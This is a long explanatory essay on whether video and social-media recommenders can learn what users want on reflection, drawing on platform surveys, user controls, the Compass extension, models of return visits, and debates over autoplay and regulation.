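Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, shows a question on about 0.5% of video views, because asking more often would annoy people, according to Li, He and colleagues (2026) in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*. Fewer than 2% of those questions get a click, so the platform gets less than one answer per 10,000 views. At that rate, someone who watched a hundred clips every evening would answer fewer than four questions a year on average.

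There are so few survey answers that behavioural data would outweigh them in ordinary training. The engineers gave the survey its own small set of parameters inside the ranking model, so that the answers could adjust the ranking without having to outweigh billions of clicks. They report that the change improved satisfaction in live tests. It makes better use of the answers, but four taps a year still provide very little information about any one viewer, and the model infers most things about her from other people.

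The people who answer surveys aren't a random sample. In *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues (2020) studied a large Google recommender whose users answered roughly 2% of surveys, and found that response rates rose with satisfaction. Yu and colleagues found that one of the best predictors of whether a TikTok user will answer a survey is how many she has answered before, which suggests that the same people answer repeatedly.

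Both companies correct for this by weighting. Imagine a platform that shows 10,000 surveys to heavy users and 10,000 to occasional ones. Among the heavy users, 4% answer, and 360 of the 400 answers are "satisfied". Among the occasional users, 1% answer, and 50 of the 100 are "satisfied". Taken together, 410 of 500 answers are positive, or 82%. But each heavy user who answered stands for 25 who saw the survey, and each occasional user stands for 100. Weighted accordingly, the figure is

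(360 × 25 + 50 × 100) / (400 × 25 + 100 × 100) = 14,000 / 20,000 = 70%

When Christakopoulou and colleagues used such weights in a live ranking, signs of dissatisfaction fell overall, and most among people who seldom answer surveys. The correction depends on the platform having data on what distinguishes people who answer from those who don't. Suppose two occasional users look identical in the data, but the one who is disgusted with her evening dismisses the survey and the contented one answers it. Then the 50% in the example is too high, and weighting by user type won't reveal the error.

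The choice of videos to ask about also matters. Kuaishou asks only after someone has watched for seven seconds or half the video, so that the answer is based on some experience of it. The viewer swipes past documentaries faster than that, so she would never be asked about them. Bakhshi and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about randomly chosen videos, including ones people had skipped.

### What the answers mean

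Participants at the workshop complained that users rarely pick anything below 4 when a survey offers a scale from 1 to 5. "Worth your time" is a low bar, and Cunningham and colleagues think this is why YouTube once offered the options "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". Having four positive options lets users distinguish a decent video from an excellent one.

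Platforms have also found significant gaps between answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" In the survey by Bakhshi and colleagues, when videos were about learning, motivation or DIY, people's intention to return correlated more strongly with whether the videos were worth their time (0.69) than with whether they matched their interests (0.55). For celebrities, technology and fashion, the correlation was stronger with matching interests (0.65) than with being worth their time (0.51). So the same question may measure something different from one topic to the next.

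Since the company writes the question, it can try several and keep the one whose answers it likes. Cunningham and colleagues say that a platform can look for an innocuous question to justify a more controversial intervention. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the "good for the world" question because the answers tracked other measures of misinformation. That may be a good reason to demote misinformation, but the survey makes the company's reason look like the users'.

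People may also give answers that flatter them. For example, a woman who watches gardening videos may tell a survey she wants more foreign news. Survey researchers have long tried to avoid this problem by asking indirectly. Several workshop participants said that users often answer quite differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger other people. They may dislike admitting their own anger, or they may sincerely think others are touchier. There is little direct evidence on how much people's wish to look good distorts their answers to surveys inside a feed. People have less reason to show off when they privately tap an answer on a phone than when they talk to an interviewer, but they can still flatter themselves.

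Haste is a more serious problem for anyone who wants deliberative preferences, because the platforms encourage it. Kuaishou's question, "Are you satisfied with this video?", appears at the bottom of the screen while the video plays, and users answer with a single tap. Li and colleagues chose this design to disturb people as little as possible and to record their immediate experience, which they distinguish from longer-term interests and from values. The design seems sensible for finding out whether a clip is fun, but a tap mid-clip can be as impulsive as a swipe. A question that took a minute's thought would presumably get even fewer answers than one in 10,000 views.

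Li and colleagues checked their survey against behaviour. When people tapped "Satisfied", their engagement with the video was above their own average, and when they tapped "Dissatisfied" it was below. The researchers count this agreement as evidence that the survey is valid. But a survey that always agreed with behaviour would be useless for learning deliberative preferences, because the interesting answers are the ones that disagree. Bakhshi and colleagues found very little overlap between answers to their question and likes, shares or watch time. Random tapping would produce the same result, but the answers also improved the prediction of who came back, which random taps wouldn't have done.

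Finally, the question may create the preference. Brown imagines that his unhappy lawyer becomes frustrated with her career only after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself as a lawyer. "Was this video worth your time?" might do the same to someone on her fortieth clip. This isn't necessarily bad, since people form deliberative preferences by thinking, and something has to prompt that thinking. But if the question prompts her to form a view, a slightly different question could leave her with a different view, and the platform would have no earlier preference to check it against.

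### Before, during and after

If the platform asks the viewer at lunch what she would like to see, nothing is tempting her yet, but she can only name kinds of video, and she may misjudge how tired she will be when she watches. If it asks during a clip, she knows how the clip feels so far, but not how it ends or how she will feel in the morning. Bakhshi and colleagues asked immediately after a recommended video and showed its thumbnail, so that people wouldn't have to rely on memory. The surveys at Google asked about something from the user's recent history, which gives her more distance but also more time to forget.

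None of the surveys about single videos measure what the viewer gives up by watching. In the model by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, she gives up what she could have got from doing something else. Suppose a clip is worth 0.5 to her and the same minute of sleep is worth 1. She loses 0.5 by watching, but she may well be satisfied with the clip, and she could honestly answer "Satisfied" after each of a hundred such clips. Asking about the whole session would avoid the problem, and Cunningham and colleagues mention platforms that ask people about their last session when they reopen the app. This is about as close as any platform has come to Harald's idea of having Gamaface's users look back over a timeline of their day. But only people who come back see the question, so the answers exclude anyone who deleted the app in disgust the night before.

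Session surveys are better suited to comparing feeds than to ranking individual videos. Because surveys yield orders of magnitude less data than behaviour does, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them mainly for diagnosis. If a change to the feed makes people stay longer and rate their time more highly, the content is more like salad, and the platform can safely use its behavioural data. If people stay longer but rate their time lower, the content is more like chips. In the earlier example of the increasingly moreish feed, a few hundred honest answers about each version would probably have shown that visits were losing their value.

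Real differences are usually much smaller. Two platforms at the workshop used surveys of overall satisfaction to judge product changes, and agreed that most ranking changes were too small to show up. In 2018, Facebook made one of its biggest changes, towards "meaningful social interactions", and the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. For broader outcomes such as well-being, effects are typically below 0.05 SD. By the usual statistical standards, a platform needs about 6,300 answers in each of two groups to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 SD. At a response rate of 2%, it would have to show the survey about 315,000 times per group, or nearly 8 million times for a difference of 0.01 SD, which few platforms other than the largest can do.

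### Controls that few people use

Users can also tell the platform what they want through controls such as "not interested", "see less like this", blocked topics or a switch to a chronological feed. Most platforms at the workshop said that at most a few percent of their users touch any control other than following accounts. Research at Twitter in 2022 estimated that between 1% and 10% of people opted out of the algorithmic feed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an analysis in which people used Facebook's negative reactions about 0.5% as often as its positive ones.

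An internal Meta document from 2021 suggests that low use of a platform's controls doesn't mean people are happy with their feeds. When users had to turn on a setting that hides like counts, 0.72% did. When the setting was on from the start, 35% left it on. As with Laibson's savings plans, neither number shows what people really want, but the first clearly doesn't mean that the other 99% had considered the matter and preferred to see the counts. One platform increased the use of its controls as much as tenfold by introducing them to new users, prompting people at certain points, or putting the control on each item.

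The few people who do use controls provide valuable information. Facebook trained a model on clicks on the small X in the corner of a post, and when it used the model in ranking, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. But some people use controls against each other, for example by reporting posts they don't want others to see.

Users also can't easily tell whether the controls work. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) cites a 2022 Mozilla Foundation report that found YouTube's negative feedback buttons had little effect. Pressing "not interested" on one video also doesn't show whether the viewer objected to the topic, the creator or the length. Researchers have therefore built feeds that let people say more about what they want. Some, like *Bonsai* (2025), let users build a feed from sources and rules they choose. Others re-rank an existing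 feed, as *Alexandria* (2025) does using a library of values. Still others, including *CTRL-Rec* (2025), accept requests in ordinary language, so the viewer could ask for long documentaries on weeknights and nothing about diets.

Requests in ordinary language ought to be less ambiguous than a button press, but people may not make them any more often. Participants at the 2024 workshop doubted that people who won't press a button would write full sentences. Building a feed from scratch takes even more effort and gives up what the platform's algorithm has learned from everyone else. Barua and colleagues note that even on networks that support custom feeds, only a small fraction of users build one. People who do set their preferences tend to forget about them, and meanwhile their clicks and swipes change the feed back to what it was.

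### Compass

Barua and colleagues designed Compass, a browser extension for YouTube's feed of short videos, YouTube Shorts, to deal with the forgetting. A user enters a preference as a short title, such as "scientific fun facts", and marks it "See More" or "Avoid". A language model expands the title into a list of the kinds of video it might cover. For each video coming up in the feed, Compass generates a description from the video's title, tags and three still images, and calculates how similar the description is to each preference.

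Most of the reflection happens while people scroll. If Compass can't determine whether a video fits a preference, it prompts the user to decide. A user who wanted science facts might broaden that preference by counting a video about human culture. If she dislikes a video after watching several like it, Compass suggests a new "Avoid" preference. From time to time it summarises what she has been watching and what effect her preferences have had. She can set how often these questions, suggestions and summaries appear.

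Compass changes the feed by exploiting YouTube's reliance on behaviour. When fewer than 6% of the videos over 48 hours match a "See More" preference, the extension searches for matching videos in a background tab, plays them and likes them, so that YouTube's algorithm recommends more of the same. Some people in the music experiment by Cen, Ilyas and colleagues did something similar by hand on their usual platforms. If the algorithm is slow to respond, Compass inserts a matching video directly. It deletes videos that match an "Avoid" preference before the user sees them.

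The researchers tested Compass with 15 people over 10 days. Eight used the full version and seven used a reduced version, in which they could write the same kinds of preferences on a separate page. The reduced version also filtered out unwanted videos, but it simulated engagement only when someone created a preference or pressed a button, and it never prompted anyone during viewing. Each person had up to five 30-minute sessions.

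| Average per person | Compass | Reduced version |
|---|---|---|
| Watched videos that matched a "See More" preference | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Watched videos that matched an "Avoid" preference | 6.5% | 19.0% |
| Refinements to preferences | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Rounds of simulated engagement | 21.5 | 5.9 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one for "Avoid". People with Compass also felt more in control of their feeds. They rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent, but those differences could be due to chance. Both groups found their version about equally easy to use, though one person with the reduced version forgot it existed.

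The gap in refinements is less impressive than it looks. The Compass group made 92 and the other group made one, but 76 of the 92 just marked a video as an example or counterexample of a preference, mostly in response to prompts that the other group never saw. Without those 76, the averages are 2 and 0.14 refinements per person. Deciding whether a clip about human culture counts as a "fun fact" is also a quick judgement about a category and needn't involve thinking about how one wants to spend an evening.

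The 49.3% also needs some care, because nobody asked participants whether they had wanted each video. Instead, a classifier compared the videos with the titles of people's "See More" preferences. On a test set that participants had labelled, it scored 0.675 on a scale where 1 means no false alarms and no misses. The same classifier was used for both groups, and people in both wrote about ten preferences each, so the comparison is reasonably fair. But a video can match "New York restaurants" and still be dull. Part of the difference is also by design, since Compass kept steering the feed towards matching videos and inserted 107 of them itself. The other group's feeds were improving by about six percentage points per session while the Compass group's stayed level, so the gap might have closed in a longer study.

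The two groups also had different viewing habits, which matters with only 15 people. The researchers assigned participants alternately, and by chance five of the seven people with the reduced version normally watched short videos for two hours a day or more, while none of the eight with Compass did. Heavy viewers may be harder to interest in a settings page. The researchers recruited participants, most of them between 18 and 24, through personal connections and paid them $80 each. Participants watched on computers, where most people don't watch short videos. Barua and colleagues call the results suggestive.

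The preferences people wrote don't read like an attempt to impress anyone. Across both groups, every preference about comedy or football was "See More", as were 13 of the 16 about gaming. People mostly wanted to avoid AI-generated "slop", rage bait, pranks and politics. The sample was small and young, but these preferences are evidence against the idea that people who reflect on their feeds will ask mostly for documentaries. Asking for what they wanted also didn't make their feeds measurably less varied. That is somewhat reassuring after the Twitter audit, in which a timeline built from people's stated preferences showed them more from their own political side.

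Participants rarely wrote preferences about their own habits, such as how compulsively they watched. Barua and colleagues suspect that prompts inside a feed direct people's attention to whatever is on the screen. Each session lasted a fixed half hour, so the study can't show whether people would find it easier or harder to stop when their feed is full of things they asked for.

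## Can a platform infer deliberative preferences from behaviour?

A typical viewer answers a few survey questions a year, but a platform records everything she watches and every time she comes back. Several groups of researchers have therefore looked for her deliberative preferences in that record. They accept that session length doesn't show how much of the session she wanted, so they use other behaviour, such as when she returns or how her ratings differ from her choices.

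### When people come back

*System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) starts from the intuition that gripping sessions and useful ones bring people back on different schedules. After an hour of gripping clips, a viewer may want more that night or the next morning, but the pull soon fades. If she got something of value from the hour, her reason to return lasts much longer.

They express this with a *Hawkes process*, a random sequence of events in which each event makes further events more likely for a while, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. Here the events are visits to the platform. The *intensity*, λ, is the expected rate of visits per day at a given moment:

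λ = μ + the sum, over all past visits, of [α₁β₁·exp(−β₁t) + α₂β₂·exp(−β₂t)]

In this formula, *t* is the number of days since the past visit, and μ is a base rate of visits that don't depend on earlier ones. α₁ is the average number of further visits that one visit triggers through impulse, and β₁ is the rate at which this effect fades. α₂ and β₂ are the same quantities for deliberation. Agarwal and colleagues assume that β₂ is smaller than β₁, so that the deliberative effect lasts longer.

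Suppose that both α₁ and α₂ are 0.5, β₁ is 2 per day and β₂ is 0.1 per day. A single past visit then adds these amounts to the rate:

| Time since the visit | Impulsive term | Deliberative term |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.050 |
| One day | 0.135 | 0.045 |
| Three days | 0.002 | 0.037 |

The impulsive term starts twenty times as large, but the two terms are equal after about a day and a half. In the long run, each adds about half a visit. Together they are at the limit of what the model allows, because visits would never settle at a steady rate if each one triggered one or more further visits on average.

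Suppose, with the same decay rates, that a gripping session has α₁ = 0.5 and α₂ = 0.1, and a useful session has α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.5. Each directly triggers 0.6 further visits on average, but the timing of those visits differs. This matters to a platform that judges sessions by whether people return the next day.

| Visits triggered | Within a day | Rest of the first week | After the first week |
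|---|---|---|---|
| Gripping session | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Useful session | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

The gripping session looks more than three times as good as the useful one when judged by visits within a day, but the useful session looks five times as good when judged by visits after the first week.

To connect visits with content, Agarwal and colleagues describe each item by a list of numbers for its features, which they assume the platform already knows. Each user has two unknown lists, one for what she finds moreish and one for what she finds useful. Comparing the average item in a session with each list gives two match scores between −1 and 1, which their experiments convert to α₁ and α₂ using α = (score + 1)/4. If a session scores 0.8 for moreishness and −0.2 for usefulness, α₁ is 0.45 and α₂ is 0.2. Once the platform has estimated both lists, it can rank items by usefulness alone.

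Neither α₁ nor α₂ can be negative, so no session can make the viewer less likely to return than if it had never happened. The model therefore cannot represent a session that disgusts her so much that she stays away for a week.

### Can the two effects be separated?

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, only one set of values for the two lists, the base rate, and the decay rates could produce a given pattern of visits. They also prove that the usual estimation method, which picks the values that make the observed visits most probable, comes closer to the true values as data accumulate. Roughly, the two effects can be separated because only the slow one remains long after a visit. The slow effect can therefore be estimated from the tail of the curve, and subtracting it from the beginning gives the fast one. Comparing sessions with different content then shows which features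 go with which effect.

The proof requires that the two effects fade at different rates and that sessions vary enough to cover every feature. It also requires that what the user sees doesn't depend on when she visited before. Real platforms could easily violate this condition, for example by showing their most gripping clips to someone who has been away for a week.

Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem only separates a fast effect from a slow one. Swapping the labels "impulsive" and "deliberative" would leave the formula unchanged. The slow effect counts as deliberative only because Agarwal and colleagues assume it is.

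Their experiments used only synthetic data, simulating one user who chose among 1,000 items. Their estimates improved with more visits. When the two effects faded at the same rate, the estimates of what the user found moreish and useful were very poor. They improved as the rates moved apart, until the impulsive effect faded four times as fast as the deliberative one. This test used 1,024 samples of 1,000 visits each, or about a million visits by one user. Someone who opened an app twenty times a day would need 140 years to make that many visits. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from users who behave alike, which makes the method more practical but the estimates less specific to each user.

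Agarwal and colleagues also compared two ways of recommending items. Ranking by estimated usefulness gave the simulated user the highest utility possible in the set-up. Ranking by usefulness and moreishness combined, their stand-in for engagement, gave her roughly half as much once the two conflicted even slightly. But the simulated user's behaviour followed the model exactly, so the experiments show only that the method works if the model is right. The researchers acknowledge that nobody had tested it in the real world.

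### Habits also last

The assumption that lasting effects are deliberative is questionable, because habits last too. Agarwal and colleagues exclude long-term addictive behaviour, in which a person may keep visiting regardless of her experience on the platform, but ordinary habits cause the same problem. Allcott and colleagues estimate from the screen-time experiment that a stock of habit shrinks to 0.299 of its size every three weeks, a decay rate of about 0.06 per day. Such a habit fades more slowly than the deliberative effect in the example above, so a platform using the method would probably mistake it for usefulness.

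The method can also miss useful content. If one video shows a man how to fix his tap, he has no reason to come back until something else breaks.

Agarwal and colleagues reply that there is evidence of a positive correlation between utility and long-term retention. They expect their method to be a better guide than engagement, at least for users in aggregate. That is plausible, but much weaker than the claim that a platform can infer what a particular viewer wants on reflection.

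They also warn that a platform could misuse the model. If it tried to maximise daily users, the easiest way might be to make every session moreish enough to bring people back the next day. Another objective they consider is the total utility a user gets from her visits over time. This might favour a fairly useful, fairly moreish item over the most useful one, because the moreish item brings her back more often. But this objective doesn't subtract the value of what she could have done instead, so an extra visit always counts as a gain.

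There seems to be no published test of the model on real users, though some data are relevant. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), people returned sooner after longer sessions. With sessions divided at 20 minutes, the median difference was about 2.7 hours. Either kind of pull could produce this result, and so could differences between keen and casual users. The paper also reports that saving items and exploring content in depth were among the best signs of long-term retention, while heavy but shallow browsing was often a misleading sign. This is more helpful because it supports the idea that some engagement fades quickly, but it doesn't support the idea that people endorse whatever keeps them coming back for longer.

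*Can't Stop* (2026) tested prompts that interrupted people after they had scrolled through short videos for 15 minutes. People were scrolling again within five minutes in 12.5% to 14.4% of cases, depending on the type of prompt. Such quick returns look impulsive. But the study has no data on sessions that ended before 15 minutes, so it can't show whether people return less quickly after stopping of their own accord.

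*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) presents an earlier model of visits with no impulsive component. In it, people visit more often if the utility of what they see exceeds a natural rate of decline, and less often if it doesn't, and their interest fades with extended use. If the viewer opened the app every few hours for a week, this model would imply that she was getting a lot out of it, whereas Agarwal and colleagues' model would allow that much of the pull was impulsive.

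### One trusted signal

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, use one behaviour whose meaning seems clear, the *anchor*, to interpret the rest. They treat whether a user values an item as a *latent variable*, one that nobody can observe directly but that affects behaviour the platform can observe. They applied the method to notifications that Twitter's algorithm sent to millions of users. Their anchor was the "See less often" button, which they assumed nobody presses on a notification they value.

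A simplified example shows how the anchor helps. Suppose that Twitter sends notifications about 1,000 tweets and that users value half of them, as Milli and colleagues assume. Users press "See less often" on 20, all of which must be among the 500 they don't value. They linger over 2 of those 20. If the 20 are typical of the unwanted tweets, users linger over 10% of all 500, which is 50. If they linger over 250 tweets in total, the other 200 must be ones they value. The probability that a user values a tweet she lingers over is therefore 200/250 = 0.8.

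The calculation goes wrong if the 20 aren't typical. People often open a tweet before deciding that they want fewer like it. Suppose they opened 12 of the 20, or 60%. The calculation would then give 300 opens for the 500 unwanted tweets. If they opened only 250 tweets in total, that would leave −50 opens for the tweets they valued. When Milli and colleagues ignored such connections between behaviours, nearly all of their estimates came out negative, and they had to set the negative ones to zero.

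They dealt with the problem by drawing a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of which behaviours depend on which. One version included only strict requirements, such as having to open a tweet before replying to it. The full version added that people are more likely to press "See less often" after clicking a notification in the app or opening it from their phone's home screen. The table gives the estimated probability that a user values a notification, given her behaviour. Before she does anything, it is 0.5.

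| Behaviour | No connections | Strict requirements only | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks on the notification | 0 | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Watches the video | 0 | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Follows a link | 0 | 0.320 | 0.836 |
| Replies | 0.358 | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Lingers for over 12 seconds | 0 | 0.245 | 0.948 |

The full version can also account for combinations of behaviours, which a value model with fixed weights cannot. A long stay in the app implies a probability of 0.906 after the user opens a notification from the home screen, but only 0.641 after a click inside the app, since the user was already there and may have stayed for other reasons.

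These figures are hard to accept as measures of deliberative preference. Brown listed six explanations for stopping on a video for twelve seconds, and several had nothing to do with wanting to see it. Milli and colleagues themselves mention that people reply to tweets that make them angry. A notification that draws someone into the app for much longer than she intended would get a high score for doing so.

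The choice of anchor explains part of the problem. People press "See less often" when something annoys them, but a viewer has no reason to press it on a clip that makes her laugh, even if she regrets the hour she spent watching the next day. With this anchor, "valued" comes close to meaning "not annoying". Positive signals can be ambiguous too. Milli and colleagues rejected Twitter's "favourite" button as an anchor because people also used it to bookmark tweets or end conversations.

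The method also needs an assumption about how often people click on or open notifications they value. To estimate this, Milli and colleagues compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had selected. They assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the selected ones. They warn that an algorithm trained to get clicks may get more of them without providing more value. This is a serious problem, because the method is partly meant to find out whether the algorithm's selections are valuable.

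Milli and colleagues tested their measure by checking that its results made sense, for example that a favourite was better evidence of value than a click. They didn't judge it by whether it increased engagement, because they had designed it to differ from engagement. It isn't surprising that the final version passed, though, since they had added the last connections to the network after the previous version gave unreasonable results. They suggest stronger tests, such as comparing the measure with what people say they value in surveys, or seeing whether more users complain or quit when a platform optimises for it.

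### Comparing ratings with choices

Anwar and colleagues model both choices and ratings as weighted averages of enrichment and temptation. They assume only that enrichment has more weight in ratings, because people usually reflect more when they rate something than when they pick it. The difference between ratings and choices then helps to separate enrichment from temptation, so neither behaviour needs to be a pure sign of what people want.

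For example, suppose that enrichment has a weight of 0.25 in a user's choices and 0.75 in her ratings. An item with a choice score of 6 and a rating score of 4 gives two equations:

0.25 × enrichment + 0.75 × temptation = 6

0.75 × enrichment + 0.25 × temptation = 4

The solution is an enrichment of 3 and a temptation of 7. If ratings reflected enrichment alone, however, its enrichment would simply be its rating score of 4. The assumption can change which of two items a platform should consider more enriching:

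| Item | Choice score | Rating score | Enrichment if its weight in ratings is 0.75 | Enrichment if its weight in ratings is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prank video | 6 | 4 | 3 | **4** |
| Interview | 2 | 3.5 | **4.25** | 3.5 |

The platform would estimate the weights along with everything else, using data on many users and items. Anwar and colleagues test this only with simulations, whereas Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data would determine the answer in their own model. Anwar and colleagues also need to know how enriching people's alternatives are on average, which isn't in the platform's records, and they suggest using short surveys to find out.

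Their first simulations had 1,000 artificial users, 250 items and 100 alternatives outside the platform. They compared their method with recommenders based on enrichment, temptation, ratings or clicks alone. Their method gave users the most enrichment whether the outside alternatives were better or worse than the platform's items, and even when it had to estimate the values from past behaviour.

When the outside alternatives were tempting but poor, recommending by clicks, or even by temptation alone, did better than recommending by ratings or enrichment. This is because, as in the earlier example, a viewer who is offered only the documentary watches clips on another app instead.

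Anwar and colleagues then used MovieLens, a data set with 32 million film ratings from about 201,000 people. It doesn't record which films people saw recommended or which they chose, so they simulated these choices from the dates of the ratings. They also assumed that ratings reflected enrichment alone. From this they estimated how tempting each film was to each user, treated the estimates as the truth, and simulated 50 more rounds of viewing. Their method again did better than recommending by ratings or by clicks.

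Only the ratings were real, although the paper presents this as evidence from the real world. Nobody watched a film that the method had recommended. The simulation also followed the model in which Anwar and colleagues had proved their strategy was best, so the strategy's success there is weak evidence that it would work for real viewers. The assumption about ratings is doubtful too, since someone may give five stars to a classic that bored her because she thinks it deserves them.

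The model also implies that collecting behavioural data can harm users. To learn what someone likes, a platform has to show her a wide range of items, and a wider range is more likely to include something tempting that draws her away from something better.

### Choices made in advance

Anwar and colleagues suggest that a platform could let users choose at the start between the recommender they propose and one that optimizes for engagement. They expect users always to choose the proposed recommender, because it serves the goals users have when they make that choice. A viewer who chose in the middle of a stream of clips might decide differently. A platform could therefore also measure deliberative preferences by comparing what people choose for later with what they choose for now.

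Suppose that at noon 100 viewers choose something to watch at 10 p.m., and 60 pick a documentary over clips. When they choose again at 10 p.m., only 35 pick the documentary. The shift of 25 viewers is a first estimate of how much immediacy affects the choice between these two options. Repeating the comparison with other items would show which ones people favour more when they choose in advance. The DVD rentals that Milkman and colleagues studied were an unplanned version of this test, with return dates in place of a second choice.

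Such a shift doesn't have to come from impulse, even if everyone who switches does so in the same direction. Viewers may consistently prefer clips when they are exhausted, but not know at noon which evenings those will be. The platform could handle this by letting each viewer make a conditional plan, such as "the documentary, unless I'm exhausted", and counting only the evenings she departs from it.

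Watchlists already record choices made in advance, but adding a film takes no effort and doesn't commit the viewer to watching it. Her list may include films she only wishes she were the kind of person to watch. She would have more reason to choose carefully if the platform asked her at noon to pick a film for that evening and, on a few randomly selected evenings, played it regardless of what she wanted by then.

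Commitment devices provide stronger evidence, because a viewer who was only unsure whether she would be tired in the evening would normally keep the clips available. If she blocks them after 10 p.m., she presumably expects to watch them on evenings when, by her judgement at noon, she shouldn't. The people in the screen-time experiment who kept limits on their phones for weeks gave this kind of evidence.

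A platform can conclude much less when someone doesn't use such a device. A naive viewer sees no need for a block, and one who often changes her plans for good reasons would find it a nuisance. Using a block also doesn't prove that a viewer would otherwise have given in, since in Gul and Pesendorfer's model even a person who always resists temptation would rather not have to resist it. Most limits are also too coarse to help with ranking. A time cap on Instagram shows that a viewer wants to spend less time there, but not which posts she would keep.

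Researchers could try using an advance choice as the anchor in Milli and colleagues' method. They would assume that the viewer values what she picked at noon and estimate which evening behaviours tend to accompany such picks. This anchor would come closer to a deliberative preference than one based on annoyance. But researchers would have to adapt the method, because it requires that no other behaviour depends on the anchor, and a choice at noon affects what she does at 10 p.m. They would also have to assume that people judge better away from temptation, and as Bernheim and Rangel argued, choices made away from temptation can't establish that.

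### Two viewers with the same record

Suppose two women each open a video app at nine every evening and watch clips for an hour. Neither has ever pressed "See less often". Both give clips three stars and documentaries five, and each has an unopened documentary on her watchlist. One has thought about her evenings and is content with them, and she gives documentaries five stars because she admires how well they are made. The other wishes every night that she had stopped sooner. Any method that uses only their records will reach the same conclusion about both, so it will be wrong about at least one of them.

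Their records would probably differ eventually, because the second woman might set a limit or delete the app. But the platform would still have to interpret the difference. Someone who deletes an app may have thought the decision through, or she may have deleted it in a moment of self-disgust and will reinstall it the next day.

Researchers disagree even about how to interpret a user opening the app. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the deliberative self decides whether to visit, so regular visits are evidence that the app is worthwhile. Shirali likewise treats the decision to start on a recommendation as deliberative. Agarwal and colleagues instead treat visits as a mixture of impulse and deliberation. More data could show which model best predicts when the two women will open the app, but not which woman is glad she opened it.

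## Which preference should a recommender serve, and who may decide?

A platform has to choose what to put at the top of each woman's screen without knowing which of them is glad she opened the app. If it shows both of them clips, it fails the one who wishes she had stopped. If it puts the documentary first for both, it treats the other woman's settled choice as a lapse. People disagree about what the platform should do partly because they disagree about which error is worse, and partly because they disagree about who should get to decide.

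### For the choice made in the evening

Rest and amusement are real goods, so someone who laughs at silly clips for an hour after a twelve-hour shift hasn't necessarily failed at anything. She knows better than an engineer or a legislator how tired she is, and outsiders tend to mistake their own tastes for her interests. Earlier critics had similar worries about novels, comics and television. Silberling, in *Meta, Google, and TikTok sue California AG over teen social media law*, quotes a TikTok spokesperson making the related point that bookshops, television networks and streaming services all select things to suit people's preferences.

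But a bookshop doesn't open the next book and put it in the customer's hands. If we should respect what the viewer chooses at 10 p.m., we have a reason to keep the clips on her screen, but a much weaker reason to autoplay them, because she doesn't choose a clip that starts by itself. A defender of autoplay could answer that drifting is part of the pleasure, and that nobody on a sofa wants to make forty decisions in an hour. That is probably true of the contented woman, but the other woman would have been grateful for the chance to decide.

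### For the choice made on reflection

When the viewer thinks back on the evening, she can consider both the clips and the tiredness, and she is the one who has to live with both. She can also give reasons for her decision, which lets her hold a platform to it. If she has asked for long films on weeknights and the feed is full of pranks, she can point out the difference. Because she sets the standard, no one has to decide that documentaries are better than comedy in order to serve it. People who tested the Compass extension asked for comedy and football, among other things.

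A platform can only estimate a user's deliberative preferences, and even Meta's improved model for Facebook Reels was often wrong. When a platform ranks a video lower because it predicts that she wouldn't endorse watching it, it puts a guess ahead of what she did. That seems easier to defend when the guess is based on a topic she blocked or a limit she has kept for months than when it is based on survey answers from similar people. A platform that serves deliberative preferences could therefore still give a lot of weight to behaviour, because it often has little other evidence.

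### Letting each user set the balance

Since people differ, a platform could give everyone a slider that runs from "what I usually watch" to "what I said I wanted". Brown discusses more ambitious versions. Francis Fukuyama has proposed *middleware*, which is third-party software that people connect to their accounts to replace the platform's ranking. A coalition of universities, for instance, could provide a filter. Nick Schuster and Seth Lazar (2024) favour assistants built on language models that would act as an "attention guardian". Such an assistant would learn what kind of experience a person wants and fetch suitable content, so that she needn't open the app.

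But the designer of any such control has to decide when changes take effect. If the viewer can move the slider at 10 p.m. and see the result at once, she sets the balance on impulse. If changes take effect the next day, as they did in Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment, she sets it by planning ahead. The designer's choice therefore settles much of the conflict that the slider was meant to leave to her. Letting her choose the delay would raise the same problem, because her choice would also depend on when she made it.

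Individual settings also can't help someone in a collective trap, such as a student who would leave an app only if her friends left with her.

### Limits that don't depend on what the user wants

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is never sufficient reason to force him to do something, but that preventing harm to others can be. A recommender that serves people's considered preferences can still harm others, because people can want harmful things even after careful thought. A man may decide on reflection, for example, to spend his evenings digging through a rival's old posts. In the Twitter audit, the timeline built from users' stated preferences contained about as much hostility towards their political opponents as the engagement timeline. If that hostility does harm, it does so even when readers endorse seeing it.

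Mill's principle is hard to apply to a feed because nobody can assess the harm by looking at one user's choices. A ranking that promotes hostile posts to millions of people might do a good deal of harm, even though one such post in one person's feed does almost none. Someone also has to decide which posts are harmful, and could use that power to bury opinions that are merely unpopular.

A standard of welfare would go further and protect the user. California tried to write one into its Age-Appropriate Design Code, which restricts what businesses may do with children's data. In March 2026, the federal appeals court for the western states held that two of the code's standards were unconstitutionally vague (Johnson, 2026, *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*). One required certain uses of data to be in children's "best interests", and the other prohibited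 "material detriment" to a child. The judges thought businesses couldn't tell whether lost sleep, distraction or hurt feelings counted as detriment. California pointed out that family courts apply a best-interests test all the time. But a family court examines one particular child, while a platform has to apply a rule to millions of children it doesn't know individually.

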